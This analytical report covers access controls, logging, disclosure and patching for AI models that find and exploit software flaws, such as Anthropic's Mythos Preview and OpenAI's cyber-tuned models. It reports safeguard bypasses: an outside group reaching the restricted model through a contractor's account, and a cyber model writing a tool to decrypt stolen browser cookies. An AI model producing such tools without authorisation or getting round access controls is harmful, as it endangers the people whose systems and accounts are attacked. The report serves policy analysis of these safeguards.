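# Governing AI Models That Can Find and Exploit Software Flaws: Access, Records, Disclosure and Patching

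## What the safeguards around a security-capable model have to do

Some AI models can now find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The models' developers limit who may use them for security work, record that use, and follow rules on when to make a flaw public and how to get a fix to the people who need it. Most of these arrangements date from 2026, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers.

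A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as read another user's files or take over a machine. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Until recently, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits took rare skill, so many flaws remained in widely used programs for years. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too risky to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a restricted release to selected organisations, claims that such models can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

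That is a company describing its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government directorate that researches advanced AI, provided an outside measure. The Institute had access to the model and in April published an evaluation of its performance in simulated attacks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The Institute's tests include cyber ranges, which simulate attacks that take many steps. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of its ranges from start to finish. Because the ranges are simulations, the result does not show how likely an attack is to succeed against a particular company whose staff are watching the network. It does suggest that someone who can get the model to cooperate no longer needs to know how to carry out every stage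 of an attack. In the same update, Anthropic acknowledged that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models at this level.

### Why refusals do not settle the matter

The obvious safeguard is to train the model to refuse. Developers also add classifiers, automated filters that inspect requests and outputs and block or flag some of them. These safeguards work fairly well for requests that nobody has a good reason to make, but security work involves fewer of those than you might expect.

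Proving that a software flaw is exploitable is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. Suppose a user gives the model a program, points to a suspected flaw and asks for proof that it can be exploited. The program's developers need the answer because they should fix exploitable flaws first. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems and report weaknesses, needs it too, and so does a thief. All three could send the same request and use the same output.

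Whether the model should help therefore depends on who is asking, about whose system, and under what authority. The request does not reliably show any of this, since anyone can claim to be a tester with a signed contract. A strict filter stops defenders from doing their jobs. Anthropic expected this when it announced new safeguards in April, and it promised a verification programme for security professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards would obstruct. A loose filter lets the model help attackers as well. Attackers can also use jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Better filters can reduce both kinds of error, but they cannot establish facts about the user that are missing from the text.

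Developers have to get those facts some other way and plan for what happens after the model finds a flaw. The history of a single flaw shows where the controls apply.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library that, by Anthropic's account, billions of devices use. One of its jobs is to check certificates, the digital credentials by which a website proves that it is the site it claims to be. In March 2026 Mythos Preview found that wolfSSL did not check certain certificates strictly enough, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge them. A fake bank site with such a certificate would have looked genuine to the visitor. The flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, for which no fix exists.

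The flaw is now called CVE-2026-5194, its identifier in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The dates below come from MITRE's CVE record, *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), and from Anthropic's finding card, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA*, part of the company's public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
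|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic logs the flaw and reports it; wolfSSL acknowledges the report | 0 |
| 30 March | wolfSSL reserves a CVE number | 4 |
| 8 April | wolfSSL releases version 5.9.1, which contains the fix | 13 |
| 9 April | wolfSSL publishes the CVE record | 14 |
| 2 June | Anthropic publishes its analysis of the flaw | 68 |

**Discovery.** Anthropic ran the model itself in this case, twelve days before it announced the restricted release. The same run by someone else could have produced the same forgery tool. The control at this stage is user selection. The developer decides which people and organisations may use the model, and often assigns each an access tier, which sets the security tasks a vetted user may do with it. (Anthropic has had three such tiers since October 2026.) Selection keeps out strangers and gives approved users something to lose. But vetting only establishes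 who held the account on the day of the check. It does not stop someone from stealing an approved account, or an employee of an approved firm from taking a finding home, and it does not restrict people who use other models.

Usage records fill part of that gap. Under data retention, the developer stores users' requests and outputs for a set time so that it can investigate misuse. If someone had used a forged certificate in early April, stored sessions might have shown which account produced the exploit. An abrupt change in an account's requests can also be a sign of theft. But records help mostly after the event, and they cover only the developer's own service, so they don't show what happens to an exploit once a user has copied it elsewhere. If a customer has zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store requests and outputs, an investigator would have no sessions to read.

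Each reported flaw needs triage, which means checking whether it is real, how severe it is and what to fix first. Anthropic normally hands this to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the flaw, rates it and writes the report. For the wolfSSL flaw, Anthropic's own staff did the triage and sent the report the same day, and the card shows no rating from an outside firm. wolfSSL rated the flaw critical, as Claude had. The speed seems right for a flaw this serious, and the independent check came from the people who knew the code best. But Anthropic acknowledges that reports it sends directly may include false alarms, which the recipient then has to weed out. That is probably harder for the many maintainers, the people or groups responsible for open-source projects, who work unpaid than for wolfSSL, which has paying customers and a support desk.

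**Private report.** Anthropic and wolfSSL followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing details only later, under agreed or announced rules. They kept the flaw secret for the thirteen days before the release. Such a period is called an embargo when those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret to give the maintainer time to prepare a fix. To encourage the maintainer to use that time, the usual rule sets a deadline, allowing publication 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Several organisations have since moved to shorten these periods.

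An embargo binds only those who have agreed to it, and other people may be looking at the same code, as seems to have happened with wolfSSL. *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (Solar Designer, 2026), posted to a public security mailing list, contains the release notes, which cover 21 numbered vulnerabilities. wolfSSL credited one to Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, seven to the firm Calif working with Claude, and the other thirteen to outside researchers. Two of those thirteen, CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-5448, also appear among the findings that Anthropic attributes to its own models, although wolfSSL thanked a team at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology for them. Most likely, two groups found the same flaws independently before the release. Both reported what they found, but the embargo rules don't prevent someone else from finding the same flaws and not reporting them.

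**Patch coordination** is the work of getting a fix written, tested and released by the people who control the code. Anthropic attached a proposed fix to its report, which saved the maintainer some effort. wolfSSL's own list of vulnerabilities gives the time to fix as one day. That is presumably how long it took to write the fix, since the release came on day thirteen and also repaired twenty other vulnerabilities. Anthropic puts the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds at two weeks, so wolfSSL was about typical. Whoever reports a flaw can supply evidence, code and a deadline, but cannot make the maintainers release a fix.

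**Publication.** The CVE record went public the day after the release, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Users need this notice so they know to install the fix promptly. But the record also links to the change in wolfSSL's source code, and a skilled attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Anthropic waited until 55 days after the patch to publish its own analysis, ten days longer than the convention suggests. The delay denied attackers a ready explanation, but anyone prepared to study the fix could still find the flaw, and these models have made studying code easy.

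**Installation.** The last stage is the patch gap, the time users take to install a fix after its release. Neither Anthropic nor wolfSSL controls this stage. Public bodies can pass the warning on, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security did on 13 April in its *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026), but an advisory only encourages people to update.

The Linux distribution Debian packages wolfSSL. On 21 May, six weeks after the release, Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* listed the development branches as fixed and three older releases as still containing the vulnerable code. Debian's security team had marked the flaw a minor issue, while wolfSSL had called it critical. Both ratings may be defensible, because exposure depends on how each product is built. wolfSSL's recommendation to update applies to builds with particular signature methods enabled together. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194* lists the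 company's version of the MariaDB database as unaffected because it uses a different cryptography library. A severity score describes the flaw in general, so somebody still has to work out what it means for each system.

The update was not enough for some users. wolfSSL's *Guidance for FIPS Customers* (27 April 2026) covers builds licensed for FIPS, a US government standard for cryptography. Customers with these builds whose programs call the signature-checking function directly might stay exposed until they searched their code and added a check by hand. A model developer can't do that for them or find out whether they have done it.

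The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recorded no exploitation of the flaw as of 21 April, according to the database entry at GCVE (2026). In October, an automated forecast in the same entry put the probability of exploitation at about 0.3%. This is somewhat reassuring, but exploitation may have gone unrecorded because a good forgery is hard for its victim to notice.

### Widening, managing or denying access

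User selection is the control that a developer can set most freely, and policy researchers had a framework for it a year before Mythos Preview. In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Asymmetry by Design*. Its central idea is differential access, which means shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A developer weighs how dangerous the model is, how securely a given defender can handle it and how much depends on that defender, and picks one of three approaches.

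- *Promote access.* For lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens the model widely and pushes defenders to adopt it, for instance with early access or subsidies. More defenders benefit, and so does anyone else who turns up.
- *Manage access.* For medium risk, the developer checks identities and controls what each user may do. IAPS suggested that a large number of vetted researchers might get help with exploits under monitoring. The approach is laborious to run and slows adoption.
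- *Deny by default.* For the highest risk, only a select few get in. In one version a government or other operator keeps the model to itself and runs test attacks for organisations that ask, so that they receive the results without ever holding an account.

Even the last approach is meant to give defenders some benefit. IAPS argued that a developer who considers only misuse can leave defenders worse off, because a determined attacker may get similar abilities from a stolen model or from an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's vetting or logging. Defenders who obeyed the rules would then face those attackers without comparable tools.

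*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), written after the first restricted releases, notes that Anthropic's programme resembled a proposal in the 2025 report that Ee and Kraprayoon co-wrote. Under that proposal, a small coalition of firms central to the software supply chain would use AI to find and fix flaws in their own code. The paper defends managed access as a way to gain time but lists three drawbacks: useful models reach the market later, outsiders struggle to check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, and the divide between those with access and those without becomes sharper. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities tend to be left without access, and an account alone would not help them much because they lack the staff to act on what a model finds. Chatham House makes a similar complaint about countries. By June 2026 the UK's Institute had received access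 to Mythos and Anthropic had reportedly offered it to the EU, but most governments had no access.

A more basic objection is that access is the wrong focus. *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, argues that defenders have always had to find and patch bugs before attackers reach them, and that this remains a better strategy than restricting the tools. The wolfSSL case partly supports this, since the patch removed the flaw and restricting Mythos Preview did not fix the Debian releases that still had it in May. But the patch took thirteen days to arrive, and those days were safer because few people had a model that could find the flaw. Patching and restricting access therefore conflict less than the paper implies. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, calls the companies' programmes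 important steps but limited in scope, and argues that the US government should extend them.

Restricting access to a model delays the public release of similar capabilities, but the available estimate of that delay is rough. Based on past trends, Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by about eight months. Counting from April 2026, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would be available around the end of the year.

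## Project Glasswing: choosing the first users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of companies and foundations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. This was close to what IAPS had called denying access by default, with a private company choosing the few organisations that received access.

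### Members and terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

In April, Anthropic's selection rule was general. It wanted partners with "foundational systems", meaning code so widely used that a flaw in it exposes a great many people. The June expansion showed more clearly what this meant. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could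 affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain how it reached that figure. Because the estimate covers only "most" partners, it seems to be more a description of the group than a condition of entry. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the company did not list them.

Choosing members by reach makes sense when places are limited. When a vendor fixes its product, every customer can install the fix, so giving one vendor access may protect thousands of organisations that never use the model. This method helps less with weaknesses specific to one organisation. A small hospital benefits when the maker of its operating system patches a flaw, but nobody uses Mythos Preview to check the hospital's own badly configured network.

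Partners could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in software they held, test compiled programs without the source code, secure devices such as laptops and servers, and do penetration testing. An attacker would want help with most of the same tasks, so the main restriction was on whose systems the partners tested. Some uses had little to do with finding bugs. Anthropic says the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had taken over a customer's email.

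Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million per member if split equally among the first 50 or so. After the credits, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a chunk of text about the length of a short word. At those prices, a scan that read ten million tokens of code and wrote one million tokens of analysis would cost $375. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

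### What the partners reported, and what outsiders could check

On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects other companies' websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

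The 10,000 figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic credits it to the partners and itself in one place and to the partners alone in another, and does not say who rated the flaws. In the company's separate scan of open-source code, reviewers checked flaws that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62%. If the partners' total rests on the model's own ratings and reviewers would confirm the same share, about 6,200 of the flaws would be high or critical, which is still a lot for six weeks.

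Much larger numbers came out in October. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's open-source scan added 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partners' total comes from a survey, and 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

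Anthropic called 129,000 an undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The 33 members that answered the survey were about a sixth of the roughly 200 in Glasswing by then, so the total would be about five times higher if the other members found nearly as much on average. That assumption looks generous, because about 150 members joined in June and had at most two months to find anything before the survey period closed. Organisations with a lot to report may also have been more willing to answer.

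Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the partners' findings for the usual reasons behind coordinated disclosure. Those are good reasons to withhold the details of an unpatched bug, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of bugs each partner has fixed.

The public CVE catalogue offers some independent evidence. In April the security firm VulnCheck searched every record that mentioned Anthropic and found 40 that credited the company's researchers or its collaborators. Only one, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was explicitly linked to Glasswing. VulnCheck also believed that three flaws Anthropic had showcased, in OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, were still under embargo, although Anthropic said that the maintainers had patched them all. Anthropic was right about OpenBSD, at least. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude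 Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records and found that the project had released it on 25 March and that the code around it was 27 years old, as Anthropic had claimed.

By November, VulnCheck's list had grown to 442 CVE records that the researcher Patrick Garrity could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he took this as a sign that the project had been oversold. The count is a fair check on the claims about open-source software, but it covers few of the partners' discoveries. When Cloudflare repairs its own internal systems, there is usually no CVE record because customers have no product to update. A partner that finds a flaw in its own product may also publish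 it without mentioning the model.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text, for its open-source findings. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, once the company publishes a finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text matches the one hashed earlier. The public has no equivalent way to check the partners' private results.

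Anthropic had promised to report publicly by 6 July, within 90 days, on what it had learned and on the flaws fixed, as far as it could disclose them. A critic of the project, writing in flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), advised readers to postpone any decision that depended on the Mythos claims until then. No separate report seems to have appeared around that date, though one may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic may consider its May update to have kept the promise, since it came on day 45 and described lessons and totals. But the update lacked the most useful information, an overall count of the flaws that partners had fixed.

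### Was the head start long enough?

The case for restricting the model depends on timing. Mythos Preview can find flaws that people have missed for decades. Other developers will build models that can do the same, and some of those will reach attackers. The attackers' models will find less if the chosen defenders have fixed enough flaws by then, but if the defenders are slow, restriction will mostly produce a long list of unrepaired flaws.

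Estimates of the time available vary, partly because people have estimated different things. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos gave defenders "something like six months" before open-weight models match the leading ones at finding bugs. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. Ee and Kraprayoon used past trends to estimate a general lag of eight months. Anthropic's June forecast was about other AI companies, whether or not they publish their models' weights.

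| Forecast | What is expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos, April 2026 | Open-weight models match the leading models at finding bugs | About October 2026 |
| Ee and Kraprayoon, counted from April 2026 | Open-weight models catch up with the best restricted ones | About December 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Many other AI companies have models of Mythos's class, possibly without safeguards | December 2026 to June 2027 |

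All three are judgements or extrapolations. A proper test would run open-weight models on the same exploit benchmarks and simulated attacks as Mythos Preview. It would also measure bug-finding and exploitation separately, because Stamos's date could be right for bug-finding but too early for reliable exploits.

The evidence on repairs is thin and looks discouraging. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches released, against a combined total of roughly 135,000 flaws, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher because, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, fewer than half of the partners surveyed said how many flaws they had patched. If those partners accounted for only a fifth of the discoveries and all 9,300 patches, they would have fixed a little over a third of what they found. Even on that favorable assumption,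 most of the flaws were still open, or at least had not been reported closed.

A raw share also gives every flaw equal weight. A partner that sensibly repaired its 50 worst bugs and left 500 trivial ones would look bad in these figures. The published totals do not break patches down by severity, so readers cannot tell how common this was.

Organisations that repair their own code seem to move quickly. Anthropic sells a scanning product, Claude Security, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own software, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on volunteers. This supports choosing large software owners as the first members. But Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold to the public, so at least some of the benefit did not require the restricted model.

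The value of a head start also depends on how many flaws are left to find. Stamos described an optimistic case, in which software contains a huge but finite number of flaws that defenders can eventually exhaust, and a pessimistic one, in which each new model reveals kinds of flaw nobody had imagined. An early lead does lasting good in the first case, but in the second defenders need a new lead with every generation of models, and Glasswing would have to become permanent. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its open-source findings as duplicates, which is a little evidence that different searchers keep finding the same flaws. A head start is useful only if they do, because a fix only keeps out an attacker who would have found the same flaw. The overlap also means that a flaw awaiting repair may not stay secret for long.

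So far attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Anthropic found. Garrity knew of attacks using two of the 442 catalogued flaws, one in the publishing software Ghost and one in a file-sharing program. He concluded that the evidence did not support the talk of danger. That conclusion seems premature, because Anthropic or its collaborators reported the 442 flaws to the people who could fix them, and an attacker with a comparable model would presumably prefer flaws that nobody had reported. The low number is good news about disclosure, but it is weak evidence of what will happen once such models are common.

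Anthropic itself shortened the period of exclusivity. On 2 June it said that general release would need highly robust safeguards that no developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that filters stop some high-risk security requests and send the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative and would also block some legitimate work. Anthropic may still have lacked a precise filter and settled for a broad one, which would reconcile the two announcements. General users got the model without much of its security ability, while Glasswing members kept that ability and received an upgrade, Mythos 5.

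In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that customers on its business plans could scan their own code with Mythos 5. In the same post, it offered $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. This is consistent with what Anthropic had said since May, that checking, reporting and repairing flaws were now the steps holding everyone up.

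### Who was left waiting

Two of the eleven launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are mainly security companies, and others, such as Cisco and Microsoft, also sell security products. Competitors outside the project had to ask Anthropic for the model or do without it. Axios reported that organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying for access, and described Anthropic and OpenAI as kingmakers because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm with Mythos Preview could find flaws sooner, build better products and win customers from an equally competent firm that Anthropic had not picked.

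In Anthropic's defence, a company that believed the model was dangerous could not give everyone access, so it had to choose. A security vendor with millions of customers is a reasonable early pick if the criterion is reach. Members' advantage may also be temporary, since membership roughly quadrupled in June and wider programmes followed. It is still unclear whether members gained ground on their rivals, which Axios listed as something to watch.

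The complaint still stands because Anthropic wrote the criteria, applied them and sold the product, and rejected applicants could not appeal to an outside body. The company seemed aware of the problem. In April it suggested that an independent organisation bringing together companies and public agencies might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. Six months later Anthropic was still running the selection, although it had begun to share some of the vetting with the US government.

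Smaller projects and poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that they had little chance of being chosen. The *Financial Times*, citing a person familiar with the matter, named fourteen countries in the June expansion. The list, repeated in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the fourteen is in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

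Maintainers of small open-source projects could apply for access through a separate scheme. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and gave the findings to their maintainers, who didn't need an account. The scanning resembles the IAPS proposal that an operator run the model on other people's behalf. But a report is less useful than a tool when the recipient has no time to act on it, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

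The company wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. Glasswing, with about 200 members, had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

### Caution or marketing

Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion "fear-based marketing". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) has no such competing interest, but in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he called the project a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The commercial setting gives some weight to the suspicion that the project serves as marketing. The June expansion followed a confidential filing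 to list Anthropic's shares, after a funding round that valued the company at close to $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*.

Willison accepted that such claims are a great way to attract publicity but thought the caution was justified this time. He cited the OpenBSD fix and two maintainers with no stake in Anthropic's success. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said that AI-written bug reports had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on reports, many of them very good.

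The maintainers' testimony shows that the danger was real, but it supports Schneier on one point. They were describing reports that had reached them before Mythos Preview became public, and they did not single out one company's model. Anthropic concedes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. Its stronger claim is that Mythos Preview is better at exploiting them. In Anthropic's own test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Outside tests broadly support this ranking, including the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. The security firm XBOW called Mythos Preview a significant step up on its web exploit benchmark. The model also led on two academic benchmarks, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

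Schneier may well be right that people overrate Mythos Preview as a finder of bugs, but the restriction could still make sense because of what the model does after finding one. A company can also be worried and profit from being worried, and no public evidence shows which motive came first. The argument about marketing would matter much less if the partners published how many serious flaws they had found and fixed, whether or not Anthropic encouraged them to.

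### Outsiders reach the restricted model

Restricting a model only works if people not on the list stay out. Bloomberg reported in April that a handful of users in a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group got in by using that person's access and guessing where Anthropic had put the model. The group had reportedly not attempted any cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published.

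Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. A journalist's account and Anthropic's acknowledgement of an investigation make the access likely, but Anthropic has not officially confirmed it. It is unclear what Anthropic changed afterwards. The incident may have influenced the security requirements for new members in June, but those apply to partner organisations, and the weak point was reportedly one of Anthropic's own contractors.

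If the report is accurate, journalists made the access public before Anthropic did. It had lasted about two weeks by then. The group had apparently used the model continuously, so anyone monitoring that environment should have had sessions to examine.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He reasoned that access for about 40 companies probably meant access for thousands of people, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. He also said that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the leak itself. His first point is more useful, and it applies more strongly to the June expansion. Each organisation that joins can fix more flaws, but it also brings employees and contractors whose accounts someone could steal or misuse. Justin Beals of Strike Graph, which sells compliance software, told SiliconANGLE that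 approved organisations become high-value targets, and he argued for checking them continuously after admission.

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, and existing partners began moving into Specialized Access, the least restricted of the programme's three tiers. Glasswing had chosen its members mainly by how many people depended on their code. The Cyber Verification Program sorts applicants by the security work they want to do, and requires every enrolled organisation to let Anthropic retain its data so it can look for misuse.

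## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: verified identity and signed terms

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, let people doing security work apply for looser safeguards if they proved who they were and agreed to stay within authorised work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the pilot on 5 February, alongside a new coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic began two months later with a short list of organisations it had picked.

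### From one pilot to two tiers

OpenAI needed the pilot because its new filters would catch honest users. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker security skills. Verified users would run into the filters less often, and researchers who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme.

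On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria for access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them, and contrasted it with Anthropic's approach.

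The contrast was real for the lower level of access but weaker for the upper one. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited set of vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted itself. According to its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*, one factor OpenAI weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That may be a sensible factor, but two reviewers could easily disagree about it.

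By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how they differed, using a request for a working exploit of a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on.

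The next request was to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, wrote a tool to attack the address and tested it on the practice server. The published request included a target but no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. Presumably OpenAI was relying on the approval it had already given the account.

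GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, only more willing. That changed on 10 August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had also trained to find zero-days and chain exploits together. Daybreak is OpenAI's wider cyber defence programme, and Trusted Access for Cyber is the set of rules that governs access to it. The August post divided that access into two tiers:

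- *Daybreak Blue* gives access to general models, at that time GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and patch checking. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders.
- *Daybreak Red* gives access to the specialised cyber models for vulnerability research, proving that flaws are exploitable and security testing. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* specifies that these models need separate approval.

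OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test made up of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or getting round a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes the figure because it removes only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection, the filters around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained to refuse the riskiest requests, and it still does under Blue. Red replaces GPT-5.6 Sol with a model trained to refuse much less.

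Blue can still cause harm despite the 2% figure. Max Justicz, a robotics startup's technology chief and a security hobbyist, used it to find a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He pointed the model at code in which he had once found a bug, asked for others as bad or worse, and had an answer in two hours. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz told the Debian project, which fixed the flaw. OpenAI's test covers requests that sound like attacks, but a plain request to look for bugs can also produce something useful to an attacker.

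### What stays blocked

In May, OpenAI said that its safeguards still blocked credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a foothold in a hacked machine), malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems, even for approved users. An example in the August post suggests that these blocks are not absolute. It asks for a tool that gets past the permission prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Stolen cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts without a password. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Blue access, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

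A red team, which imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences, has a legitimate use for such a tool, but the model produced it from a request that mentioned no test or client. The ban on credential theft at the Red tier therefore seems to depend much more on the terms the user has signed than on the model's refusals.

### Two ways in

According to Botcrawl, in April individuals could verify their identity on a ChatGPT page, while companies asked their OpenAI representative to enrol a team. OpenAI automated the check for individuals to keep it quick. Justicz told Fernholz that he had only needed to upload a photo of his driver's licence. This one member's account suggests that the lower tier was easy to enter, though OpenAI may ask others for more.

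OpenAI put more effort into keeping other people out of approved accounts. From June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that protects against phishing. From September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in. In May, organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. These measures protect against account theft better than any identity check does, because a thief with a copied password still lacks the key.

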